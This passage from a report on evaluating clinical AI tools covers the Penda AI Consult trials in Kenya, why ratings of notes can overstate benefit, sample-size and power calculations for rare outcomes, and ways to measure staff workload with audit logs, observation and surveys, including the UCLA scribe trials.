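Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that chance could explain.

The published figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, yet fewer than one patient in 20 still felt unwell a week later. Many patients recover whatever the clinician does, and many errors are harmless. Rated errors can therefore fall substantially while patients' health changes very little.

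### When the tool improves the note

The physicians on the panel judged each visit from the record alone, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more in it. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. If an officer asks about chest pain but does not write down the answer, a reviewer will see an omission. If the tool then prompts her to add it, the "error" disappears although the patient's care is the same. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32% and where fuller notes would most reduce the number of errors reviewers find.

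Korom and colleagues had two language models rate the same kind of records as the physicians, and both models' ratings generally showed a bigger benefit than the physicians' did. In one model's ratings, treatment errors fell by 21.5%. The team suggests that Goodhart's Law may explain the difference, since a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Officers had been writing notes to satisfy one language model, and similar models then graded those notes.

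Fuller notes probably do not explain all of the improvement in ratings, since the panel also found fewer inappropriate medicines, and prescribing is part of treatment rather than documentation. But whether a prescription looks appropriate depends partly on how well the note justifies it. The panel's members also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide differences between groups, so it does not account for the better ratings, but it makes it harder to say how much one avoided error matters.

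Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested the weakness directly in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, an experiment at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. For 59 patients, academic physicians also rated the two versions from the written notes.

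The academic reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans for 59 patients, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of less than four points, which was not statistically significant. Across all 450 patients with complete ratings, the drop was less than one point. The health workers said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

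Laboratory tests provided a further check. After seeing the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who turned out not to have malaria, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infection. They missed as many real cases as before.

The academic reviewers may still have been right. Abaluck and colleagues had picked the 59 patients because the treating physician saw a serious problem in the original plan or a large change between versions, so these patients were not typical. Much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academic reviewers may have understood its long-term dangers better, while the treating physicians may have known which patients would keep up a more demanding treatment. But the same plans looked much better to people who had only the notes, so a hospital whose tool writes, prompts or edits notes needs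 at least one measure that doesn't come from them.

Outcomes based on patients' behaviour can mislead too. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. Some people seem to go elsewhere when they do not get the drug they expected. A tool that prevented unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions could therefore increase visits to other clinics, and a hospital that counted those visits as failures would conclude that the tool had done harm.

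### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tracked patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025, they randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, each officer forming a cluster, to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

In PATH's trial of clinicians with and without large language model assistance, the primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure meant a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or any of a list of safety events ranging from an inappropriate prescription or missed diagnosis to death. *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), which PATH published before enrolment began, lists return visits and emergency care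 as the main targets. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians independently judged each reported event.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which was not statistically significant.

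The expert panel again preferred the AI arm's records. Among 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were each about 1.7 times as high as in the control arm. The panel did not know who had used AI, but officers could copy the tool's suggestions straight into the record, so the better ratings may not reflect better care. Measures of specific decisions differed little between the arms. Officers correctly prescribed or withheld antibiotics for 42% of patients with a fever in the AI arm and 46% in the control arm. Officers with the tool did not start more patients on treatment for high blood pressure either. These groups were small, so the trial could have missed real changes.

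The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if it faulted every case in which officers followed the advice fully or not at all, it must also have faulted at least 289 in which they followed it partly. Much of the tool's possible benefit was therefore lost after a correct alert reached the right person.

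### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw percentages slightly favour the control arm (odds ratio 1.08), but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours AI Consult. The adjusted model gives each clinic and each officer its own baseline risk of treatment failure and estimates the tool's effect against those baselines. The two results can differ this much if the AI arm had more of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often.

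The split between AI and control patients varied widely by clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 trial patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, they saw 90 with AI and 585 without. The eight clinics where AI patients outnumbered control patients accounted for 70% of the AI arm but 32% of the control arm.

Agweyu and colleagues report the number of patients at each clinic, but not the number of failures. The table below uses their patient numbers and their total failures in each arm. The split of failures between the two groups of clinics is invented, to test whether the imbalance is large enough to reverse the result.

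| Clinics | Control arm: failures / patients | AI arm: failures / patients | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with more AI patients | 52 / 1,511 (3.4%) | 88 / 3,291 (2.7%) | 0.77 |
| Eight with more control patients | 42 / 3,143 (1.3%) | 14 / 1,402 (1.0%) | 0.74 |
| All 16 | 94 / 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 / 4,693 (2.2%) | 1.08 |

In this example, AI patients do better in both groups of clinics and worse overall. This would require treatment to fail about two and a half times as often in the clinics with more AI patients as in the others. That difference is large but conceivable, since Penda's clinics serve different populations. Differences between officers may also have contributed, because an officer with hundreds of patients has more weight in the raw percentages than in the model.

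The adjusted figure is the trial's main analysis and the better guide to the tool's effect. Adding patients' age, sex and diagnosis and officers' experience to the model gave a similar odds ratio of 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). Still, when an adjustment moves a result from one side of 1 to the other, the conclusion depends heavily on the model. The trial could have relied less on the model by randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Penda had done a few months earlier. Agweyu and colleagues describe randomising them in small blocks, but not by clinic.

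Readers also need to know which measure a headline figure comes from. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio, but the number of failures was higher with the tool.

### No benefit, or too few events

One reading of the trial is that AI Consult did not help patients. More treatments failed in the AI arm, the confidence interval includes 1, and specific prescribing decisions did not improve. The clearest gains were in ratings of notes, which the tool can influence directly. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care conditions get better on their own, so even much better reasoning may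 change outcomes only slightly.

The trial may instead have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, with a best estimate of five fewer. Prior use of the tool may also have narrowed the difference between the arms. The trial began four days after Penda's earlier study ended, in the same network, so some officers in the control arm had probably used the tool for months and kept some of what they had learned.

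Both readings are compatible with the data, and "no benefit shown" is the accurate summary. The trial is evidence against a very large effect, because a halving of failures lies outside the confidence interval. Agweyu and colleagues report that the adjusted estimate favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

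The trial's evidence on safety is thin for the same reason. Seventeen patients in the control arm and 14 in the AI arm were hospitalized or died. The odds ratio was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, which does not rule out a near doubling of the odds. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but also caution that they set no non-inferiority margin and that finding no difference does not establish equal safety.

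### How many patients a rare outcome needs

A hospital can work out in advance whether its pilot could detect the benefit it hopes for. **Power** is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference if an effect of a given size is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose a tool cuts treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each arm is approximately

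(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ (0.020 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the expected difference, halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

The formula assumes that patients are independent, but patients of the same clinician are not. The **intracluster correlation** (ICC) is the share of an outcome's total variation that lies between clusters. To allow for it, statisticians multiply the sample size by an inflation factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per cluster. With 90 patients per clinician and an assumed ICC of 0.01, the factor is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89, and the pilot needs about 20,400 patients per arm. Clusters of unequal size raise the number further.

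| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per arm, if independent | Patients per arm, in clusters of 90 | Clinicians needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 | about 100 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 | about 450 |
| 2.0% to 1.74% | 42,600 | 80,500 | about 1,800 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned for the top row, but with a slightly smaller inflation factor of 1.5. They attribute the trial's limited precision partly to a lower rate of events than expected, but the control arm's rate of 2.0% matched their sample-size calculation. They were optimistic in assuming that a decision-support tool would halve treatment failures. Even with their smaller inflation factor, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%.

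The bottom row shows what would happen if failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study. Even that estimate may be too high, since many failures are unrelated to errors.

The trial needed more clinicians, because running it for longer would not have been enough. Each additional patient seen by the same clinician adds less information, and the effective sample size can never exceed the number of clinicians divided by the correlation between outcomes of patients who share a clinician. For 52 clinicians and a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 5,200 independent patients, less than half of the 10,800 needed.

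Serious events are even harder to use as an outcome. Adding them as a second primary outcome would have required more than 100,000 patients, according to an analysis PATH commissioned, so the trial stopped at its planned size. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told NPR the number was about 139,000.

Combining several events into one outcome, as the Penda trial did, gives researchers more events to count, but the most common and mildest events then make up most of the total. At most 31 of the trial's 196 treatment failures could have involved a hospital admission or a death. Missing data also matter more when events are rare. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm. These 90 patients were only about 1% of the total, but they equal nearly half the number who had a treatment failure.

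### Choosing the measures for a pilot

Before the pilot starts, a hospital can choose its outcomes in the following order. The example is a sepsis alert in a hospital with 100 sepsis cases a month, 15% of them fatal.

1. **Name the harm the tool should prevent, and count how often it happens now.** A year of past records will give the number of events among eligible patients, and a rough intracluster correlation for the wards.

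2. **Work out the largest benefit that is plausible.** If the silent run and a few staff interviews suggest that the alert will change care for ten of every 100 patients with sepsis, and those ten are no sicker than the rest, one or two of them would have died. Even if the alert saved them all, mortality would fall only from 15% to 13.5%.

3. **Calculate whether the pilot could detect it.** That fall requires about 8,500 patients per arm, or 14 years of cases, before any allowance for clustering. Death cannot be this pilot's primary outcome. For a commoner outcome, or in a large hospital group, a patient outcome may be feasible and should then come first.

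4. **If it could not, choose the process measure with the best evidence that it affects health.** For sepsis this might be the share of patients who receive antibiotics within an hour of first meeting the criteria. If the alert moves ten patients in every 100 from late to timely treatment, say from 60% to 70%, about 350 patients per arm are enough. That is seven months of cases, again before clustering. The clock should start from vital signs and blood results, not from the alert or from a doctor's note.

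5. **Keep the patient outcome as a secondary measure.** The hospital should report deaths with a confidence interval, and should not describe an inconclusive result as proof that the alert is harmless or useless.

6. **Add two or three process measures from earlier in the chain.** The share of alerts that a nurse answers within 15 minutes, and the share that lead to an examination, will help to show where an unsuccessful alert failed. How far such steps explain a clinical effect is a separate causal question.

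7. **Choose a balancing measure for each likely cost.** For this alert, they could be antibiotic courses in patients without an infection, delays for other patients on the ward and nurses' time. The hospital should set a limit for each in advance, such as no more than five extra antibiotic courses per 1,000 admissions.

8. **Decide who will judge unclear cases, and from what information.** Reviewers should not know which wards had the alert. If the tool affects the notes, they should also see laboratory results and later events, or examine a sample of patients themselves.

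The hospital should name a single primary outcome because every extra one is another chance of a false positive. If a tool has no effect and the hospital tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. In the Penda trial, officers with AI Consult classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%, a statistically significant difference). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool led officers to classify some patients as "already diabetic" instead of "at risk". That may be right, but they compared many secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so chance is a reasonable explanation too.

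## Measuring workload and disruption to staff

Besides patient outcomes, a pilot has to measure how much the tool changed each staff group's work. The hospital can count minutes and events or ask staff how hard the work feels, and these two methods often produce quite different results.

### Time in the audit log

An audit log automatically records the action, time, patient and user for each click that displays or changes patient data in the electronic health record system, according to *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*. US law requires these logs for security, so hospitals there already have the data for all their staff.

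Log entries record when each action happened, so an analyst has to work out how long the work took. One common method adds up the gaps between successive entries and drops any gap longer than an **idle cut-off**, on the assumption that the user had stopped working. Suppose a doctor opens a draft note at 9:00:00, clicks once at 9:00:30 and signs at 9:03:30. A one-minute cut-off gives 30 seconds of work, while a five-minute cut-off gives three and a half minutes. She may have spent the three-minute gap checking the draft or talking to a nurse, and the log doesn't show which.

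This is a particular problem with AI tools because they replace typing, which leaves frequent traces, with reading, which leaves few. A short cut-off can make time spent checking a draft look like time saved. Measuring how long the note window stays open instead overstates the work of anyone who leaves a note open while doing something else, as *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) points out.

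A sensible inactivity cut-off depends on the job. The 19 emergency physicians in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* generated almost ten log entries a minute, so a minute without one was a long gap. A one-minute cut-off gave a median of 1.3 hours on the computer after their shifts ended. A hospital should repeat its analysis with two or three cut-offs to check whether the tool's effect persists.

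After-hours work also has competing definitions, and *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* uses two. "Pajama time", a ready-made measure from Epic, counts charting outside 7 am to 5:30 pm on weekdays, and outside scheduled hours at weekends and on holidays. "Time outside scheduled hours" counts all use of the system more than 30 minutes before or after clinic appointments. A doctor whose clinic ends at 3 pm and who writes notes from 3:30 to 5 has no pajama time but 90 minutes outside scheduled hours. If she runs an evening clinic, her charting during that clinic counts as pajama time. Neither definition suits ward doctors who work nights. Measuring time after the end of the shift makes more sense for them.

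Analysts often divide log time by scheduled hours because clinicians with more clinics write more notes. *Cluster Analysis of Primary Care Physician Phenotypes for Electronic Health Record Use* expresses each measure per eight hours of scheduled patient time. A doctor who spends 90 minutes writing notes and has six scheduled hours scores 90 ÷ 6 × 8 = 120 minutes. If the clinic extends her schedule to seven hours, her score improves by 14%, to 103, even though she still spends 90 minutes writing notes. A pilot should therefore also report the unadjusted minutes and the number of patients.

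### Direct observation and turnaround time

Logs are good for finding out when events happened. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with an observer's in 101 clinic visits and found average differences of about a minute or less. Finding out what people do between events requires watching them.

Tan and colleagues measured documentation time in outpatient clinics at Singapore General Hospital. Five observers sat in on 169 consultations by nine clinicians, each of whom ran one session with the hospital's own AI scribe and one without. The observers timed all computer use before, during and just after each visit, including correcting the scribe's draft and copying it into the record. Documentation time fell from 5.3 minutes per patient without the scribe to 4.5 with it, and the share of the consultation that clinicians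 spent looking at the patient rose from 70% to 77%.

The study by Tan and colleagues was too small to tell whether scribes made the clinic run faster. Total time per patient did not change significantly. The estimated saving was 0.6 minutes, most of the 0.8 minutes saved on documentation, with a confidence interval from 2.6 minutes saved to 1.4 minutes lost. Their conclusion that scribes shift effort towards the patient and do not speed up the clinic therefore goes further than the data. The clinicians were also experienced users who chose their own sessions, and people may work differently with an observer in the room.

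Observation is expensive, and few researchers combine it with other methods. *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses* found only two studies that used more than one source of timing data. A hospital could have observers cover a few shifts and use their timings to check the cut-off applied to everyone else's logs.

Turnaround time is the interval between two events, such as the end of a visit and the signing of the note. At Jefferson Health, users of an AI scribe closed charts up to 39% faster, while their pajama time fell by at most 16.6% (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*). Turnaround time matters to the next clinician who needs the note, but it includes time when nobody is working on it. A note that takes five minutes to write may stay open until evening. If a scribe lets the doctor finish it at noon, turnaround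 falls by hours even though she does only slightly less work. She may also be signing sooner because she is checking the note less.

Throughput has a similar weakness as a measure of workload. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, randomised 8,240 inpatients in a Shanghai hospital and found that an AI system for orthopaedic care raised cases per bed by 9.7%. They also report less work for doctors and nurses. But more cases per bed mean more admissions and discharges, so a hospital should check that work has fallen per shift as well as per patient.

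### Alerts, overrides and interruptions

The basic measure of alert workload is the number of alerts each nurse or doctor receives per shift, including repeats. Multiplying that number by the time each alert takes gives the total time spent on alerts. The hospital with 200 encounters a day, described earlier, would have 14 flagged patients per shift at the lower threshold. If a nurse needs eight minutes to assess each patient, the assessments would take 112 minutes per shift, including about 100 minutes on patients without sepsis. At the higher threshold, with six flagged patients, they would take 48 minutes.

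An override is an alert that a clinician dismisses without taking the suggested action. Hospitals usually report overrides as a share of all alerts shown, but a high share may mean that the alerts are poor or that staff ignore good ones. In the Penda trial, the expert panel found most of the red alerts appropriate, yet officers ignored almost a quarter. A low share can also mislead, because some staff will accept an order just to clear the screen. Reviewers therefore need to check a sample of both overridden and accepted alerts.

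Staff sometimes type a reason when they override an alert, but hospitals seldom read these comments. *Why do users override alerts?* used a year of them from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. GPT-4 and two physicians each summarised the comments for eight alerts, and five specialists in decision support found GPT-4's summaries more complete and more useful. Only staff who are annoyed or conscientious enough leave comments, so the comments can help explain why alerts are overridden but can't be used to count overrides.

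Interruptions are harder to capture. A log can show that a pop-up appeared while a doctor was prescribing and how long she took to return to the prescription. But if the alert instead leads a nurse to telephone her, the log does not record the call. Counting only pop-ups will therefore make designs that replace them with phone calls seem less disruptive than they are. An observer can count both kinds of interruption per hour and time how long people take to resume their work.

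### Correction time and work moved to other staff

AI drafts reduce the writing staff have to do, but staff must check them. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a small proof-of-concept study in orthopaedics, found that physicians needed 55 seconds to edit an AI note and 81 seconds to write one from scratch. Other kinds of drafts may save no work. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a pilot of AI chart summaries for breast surgeons, found that 40% of the summaries contained errors to correct and that mental load did not clearly fall. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 patient-message conversations, which concluded that AI drafts could add editing work.

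A hospital can measure the work of correcting AI drafts as the active time between opening a draft and signing it, or as the amount of text that changes. For the second measure, it must keep the uncorrected draft, as the emergency department in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* did. Sorting the edits by type is also useful. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, reports that edits about clinical interpretation took the longest per message, but edits about scheduling took more time in total because they were more frequent. In that case, connecting the tool to the appointment system might save more time than improving its clinical interpretation.

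Clinicians may make few corrections to an AI draft because it is good or because they read it carelessly. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, AI summaries of hospital stays needed less editing than physicians' summaries to approach a set standard, but they contained more fabricated content. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of signed notes against the recording or the chart.

A tool that saves its user time can also create work for other staff. A sepsis alert that spares doctors a search through the chart may give nurses the 112 minutes of assessments. Scribes tend to produce longer notes, which take other staff longer to read. The logs of nurses, pharmacists and clerks would show some of this extra work, but researchers rarely check them. Of 21 studies of AI and mental workload in Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals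 Interacting With AI*, 19 included physicians and only three included nurses. Ready-made measures from record vendors don't help much either. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found that studies using these measures always reported durations and never mapped the connections between clinicians, which would help to trace where work had moved.

### Asking staff how hard the work is

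Four survey scales recur in this research.

| Scale | What it asks about | Range | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Task Load Index | Mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration | Usually 0 to 100, as an average | Lower |
| Physician task load | Mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort | 0 to 400, as a sum | Lower |
| Mini-Z 2.0 | Ten questions on burnout, stress, satisfaction and the work environment | 10 to 50 | Higher |
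| Professional Fulfillment Index, work exhaustion | Four questions on physical and emotional exhaustion, dread and lack of enthusiasm | 0 to 4, as an average | Lower |

Researchers often shorten or rescale these instruments, so a change in points means little without the scale's range. Gong and colleagues report that scribes lower the NASA Task Load Index by 24 to 40 points, but the studies they list under that index have baseline scores as different as 43 and 221, and one of the reported falls, 39.9 points, was on a scale of 400.

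There is no standard threshold for how large a change must be to matter, so the hospital should choose one before the pilot. It helps to translate score changes into changes in survey answers. A fall of 0.25 in work exhaustion is equivalent to everyone lowering one of four answers by one step, or a quarter of the staff lowering all four by one step. A fall of 40 in physician task load is equivalent to a fall of ten points out of 100 on each of the four questions.

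Staff who answer these surveys know whether they have the tool. They may want it to succeed or hope to keep it, and colleagues in a control group may be disappointed to go without. Reviewers treat this problem inconsistently. Gong and colleagues marked down a Wisconsin scribe trial because its respondents were unblinded, but rated the first UCLA trial at low risk on the same point, although its surveys were also unblinded.

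Survey non-response can distort results just as badly. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, by Stults and colleagues, reports a scribe pilot in which only 57 of 100 clinicians completed both surveys. Among those 57, the number with burnout fell from 24 (42.1%) to 20 (35.1%). If burnout rose by four people among the other 43, the rate across all 100 clinicians did not change.

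Staff estimates of time should be classed as opinions. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* used clinicians' memories of how long documentation took with and without the scribe as its primary outcome, even though many notes were available. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, users of generative AI believed it saved them about 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of comparable non-users.

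### The UCLA scribe trial

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, compared logged time with survey scores in a two-month randomised trial that began in November 2024. They assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes.

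Time spent in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX it fell by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds before the trial to 3 minutes 49 seconds during it. In the control group, which had no scribe, it fell by 18 seconds. The difference between the groups was therefore 23 seconds, but a pilot without a control group would have attributed all 41 to Nabla. For a doctor with 20 visits a day, saving 23 seconds a note adds up to just under eight minutes a day.

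Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, but the estimates average over all visits, including those without the scribe. That average is the right figure for a hospital that pays for licences whether or not anyone uses them. If Nabla's whole effect came from visits where physicians used it, it saved nearly 80 seconds per scribed note.

Survey scores improved with both products. Mini-Z rose by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla, which is like moving about three of the ten answers up one step. Task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX (confidence interval 7.9 to 71.9) and by 31.7 with Nabla, whose interval just included zero. Work exhaustion followed the same pattern. DAX saved no detectable time but did at least as well as Nabla on every scale.

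The evidence does not firmly establish that Nabla is the faster product. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares the two directly and reports a 7.8% advantage for Nabla, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%. Physicians also reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors.

### The UCLA trial of chart summaries

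In early 2026 a UCLA team tested Epic's chart summaries, which a language model writes from a patient's existing notes. The team randomly assigned 284 outpatient clinicians to work with or without the summaries for 90 days. An earlier pilot at NYU Langone Health, *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, had relied on 22 volunteers with a record of joining digital projects. The UCLA trial's registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, lists physician task load as the primary outcome and logged time as exploratory.

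Chin, Zhu and colleagues posted the results on the preprint server medRxiv in August 2026. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports them without confidence intervals. The tool's summaries saved 1.2 seconds per encounter, or 24 seconds over a day of 20 visits, but task load and exhaustion fell by nearly as much as they had with Nabla.

| | DAX scribe | Nabla scribe | Chart summaries |
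|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 33.5% of visits | 29.5% of visits | 14.2% of summaries |
| Logged time | 1.7% less per note, not significant | 9.5% less per note | 1.2 seconds less per encounter |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 | −31.7 | −27.4 |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.24 |

Clinicians opened or otherwise used 21.5% of the tool's summaries in the first month and 10.5% in the third. About 57% of clinicians had concerns about inaccurate information or other limitations. The share who would advise against the tool was 22 percentage points higher than the share who would warmly recommend it, a Net Promoter Score of −22.

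### Why staff feel better when little time is saved

Uncontrolled pilots show the same gap between self-reports and logs. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii. Before the pilot, 25 said they spent eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic, and afterwards six did. In the logs of the 45 heaviest users, time in notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day, while pajama time (after-hours work on records) fell by 3.6 minutes, which was not a significant change.

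The definition of pajama time could explain part of the gap, since it excludes notes written in the late afternoon. The logs also cover fewer people than the survey, but those people used the scribe most and should have saved the most time, which makes the gap harder to explain.

On an inpatient unit at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received AI drafts of discharge summaries for ten weeks. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports a significant fall in burnout. TechTarget reports that nearly a third of the doctors estimated they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average saving was 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. Of the ten doctors who answered the survey, two had higher burnout scores afterwards and three had a higher mental load.

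Selective response is the easiest explanation to test. If only satisfied users answer, scores will improve even when nobody's work has changed. This could explain much of the improvement in pilots such as the one with 57 complete responses out of 100. It doesn't explain the results in Hawaii, where all 79 clinicians completed both surveys, or in the UCLA scribe trial, where Gong and colleagues reported dropout below 5%.

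Another possibility is that the tools reduce mental effort without saving time. A doctor who no longer has to remember the conversation while typing may find the visit less tiring, even if she then spends as long checking the draft. This fits the DAX result and the extra eye contact in Singapore, but the chart summaries are harder to explain this way. The roughly 142 clinicians in that arm used about 10,600 summaries in 90 days, or about 75 each, which is little more than one per working day. By the third month they were using half as many as in the first. It is hard to see how so little use could lower scores on every workload question by seven points out of 100, unless clinicians used the summaries mainly for the most difficult charts.

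Physicians' expectations could produce a reported improvement almost regardless of how much they used the tools. UCLA recruited physicians for the scribe trial through departmental emails and referrals from their leaders, so many probably hoped to get a scribe, and the control group had to wait. If waiting put the control group in a bad mood, both products would look helpful even if they saved no time. Expectation does not explain everything, however, because people who answer out of enthusiasm should also recommend the tool, and the users of the chart summaries did not.

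Staff do not always report less strain when a hospital introduces AI. In one study reviewed by Gong and colleagues, a sepsis alert in a children's emergency department raised workload scores on the NASA index from 43 to 57, though staff may have expected an alert to be a nuisance. In another, radiologists took 23.1 minutes to read a prostate scan with AI and 15.7 minutes without it, but their workload scores did not change significantly.

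The pooled results are inconclusive. For scribes, Gong and colleagues find a fall of 0.35 in work exhaustion (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58). The **prediction interval**, the range where the true effect in a new setting would probably lie, runs from a fall of 1.03 to a rise of 0.33. The estimate comes from only three studies. One of them, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, tested message drafts in a before-and-after survey, although the review describes its pools as scribe studies only. Gong and colleagues rate the evidence that scribes reduce mental workload as moderate, the evidence on burnout as low, and that on alerts and imaging as very low. The moderate rating seems too high, because most of the scribe studies had no control group and every respondent knew who had the tool.

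Part of the benefit of scribes probably comes from lower mental effort. For chart summaries, staff expectations seem to better explain most of the effect. A hospital can easily test this by also asking staff about work that the tool does not touch. If a scribe makes writing notes feel easier but leaves the strain of answering patients' messages unchanged, lower effort is the likely cause. If both improve equally, staff may simply be pleased to have a new tool.

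A tool that benefits staff can be worth paying for even if it saves them no time. But the Stanford team warns that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients, according to epocrates.

### A minimum set of measures

A pilot needs at least the following, from the staff who have the tool and from a comparison group.

| | AI scribe | Risk alert |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of all eligible visits in which clinicians used the scribe, by month | Alerts per nurse and per doctor per shift, with repeats, and the share that were correct |
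| Direct work | Log time in notes per visit, for all visits and with two idle cut-offs | Minutes to assess each alert, from observation, multiplied by the number of alerts |
| Disruption | Total record time outside scheduled hours, in undivided minutes | Tasks interrupted per shift, including by telephone |
| Checking | Time from draft to signature, and errors in a sample of signed notes | Share of alerts overridden, with a review of some that staff overrode and some that they accepted |
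| Other staff | Note length, and log time of those who read or complete the notes | Extra tests, calls and assessments, by professional group |
| Felt burden | Physician task load, with a question about work that the scribe does not affect | NASA Task Load Index, for nurses and doctors separately |

As with balancing measures, the hospital should set limits in advance. It might keep a scribe only if task load falls by at least 30 points on a 400-point scale and errors in signed notes do not increase. For a sepsis alert, it might allow up to 60 minutes of nurses' time per shift, enough for seven assessments of eight minutes each.

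## Randomising the order of a rollout

Evaluating a tool's effect on clinical outcomes or workload requires a comparison group, and the fairest way to form one is at random. A hospital that plans to give the tool to everyone can still randomise who gets it first.

### Patients, clinicians, wards or hospitals

Randomising individual patients gives the most information per patient, and it is easy if the software can show its output for some patients and hide it for others. The drawback is **contamination**, where the tool also affects people in the comparison group. Kosmidis and colleagues describe a trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues in which a computer randomised 142 intensive-care patients. For one group, a machine-learning sepsis monitor triggered a phone call to the charge nurse, who runs the shift. The other group had the hospital's existing rule-based detector. A nurse who has taken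 several such calls may start checking all her patients for sepsis, which gives the comparison group some of the benefit. Hospital mortality was still 12.4 percentage points lower with the monitor, but with about 70 patients in each group, that is a difference of only around nine deaths.

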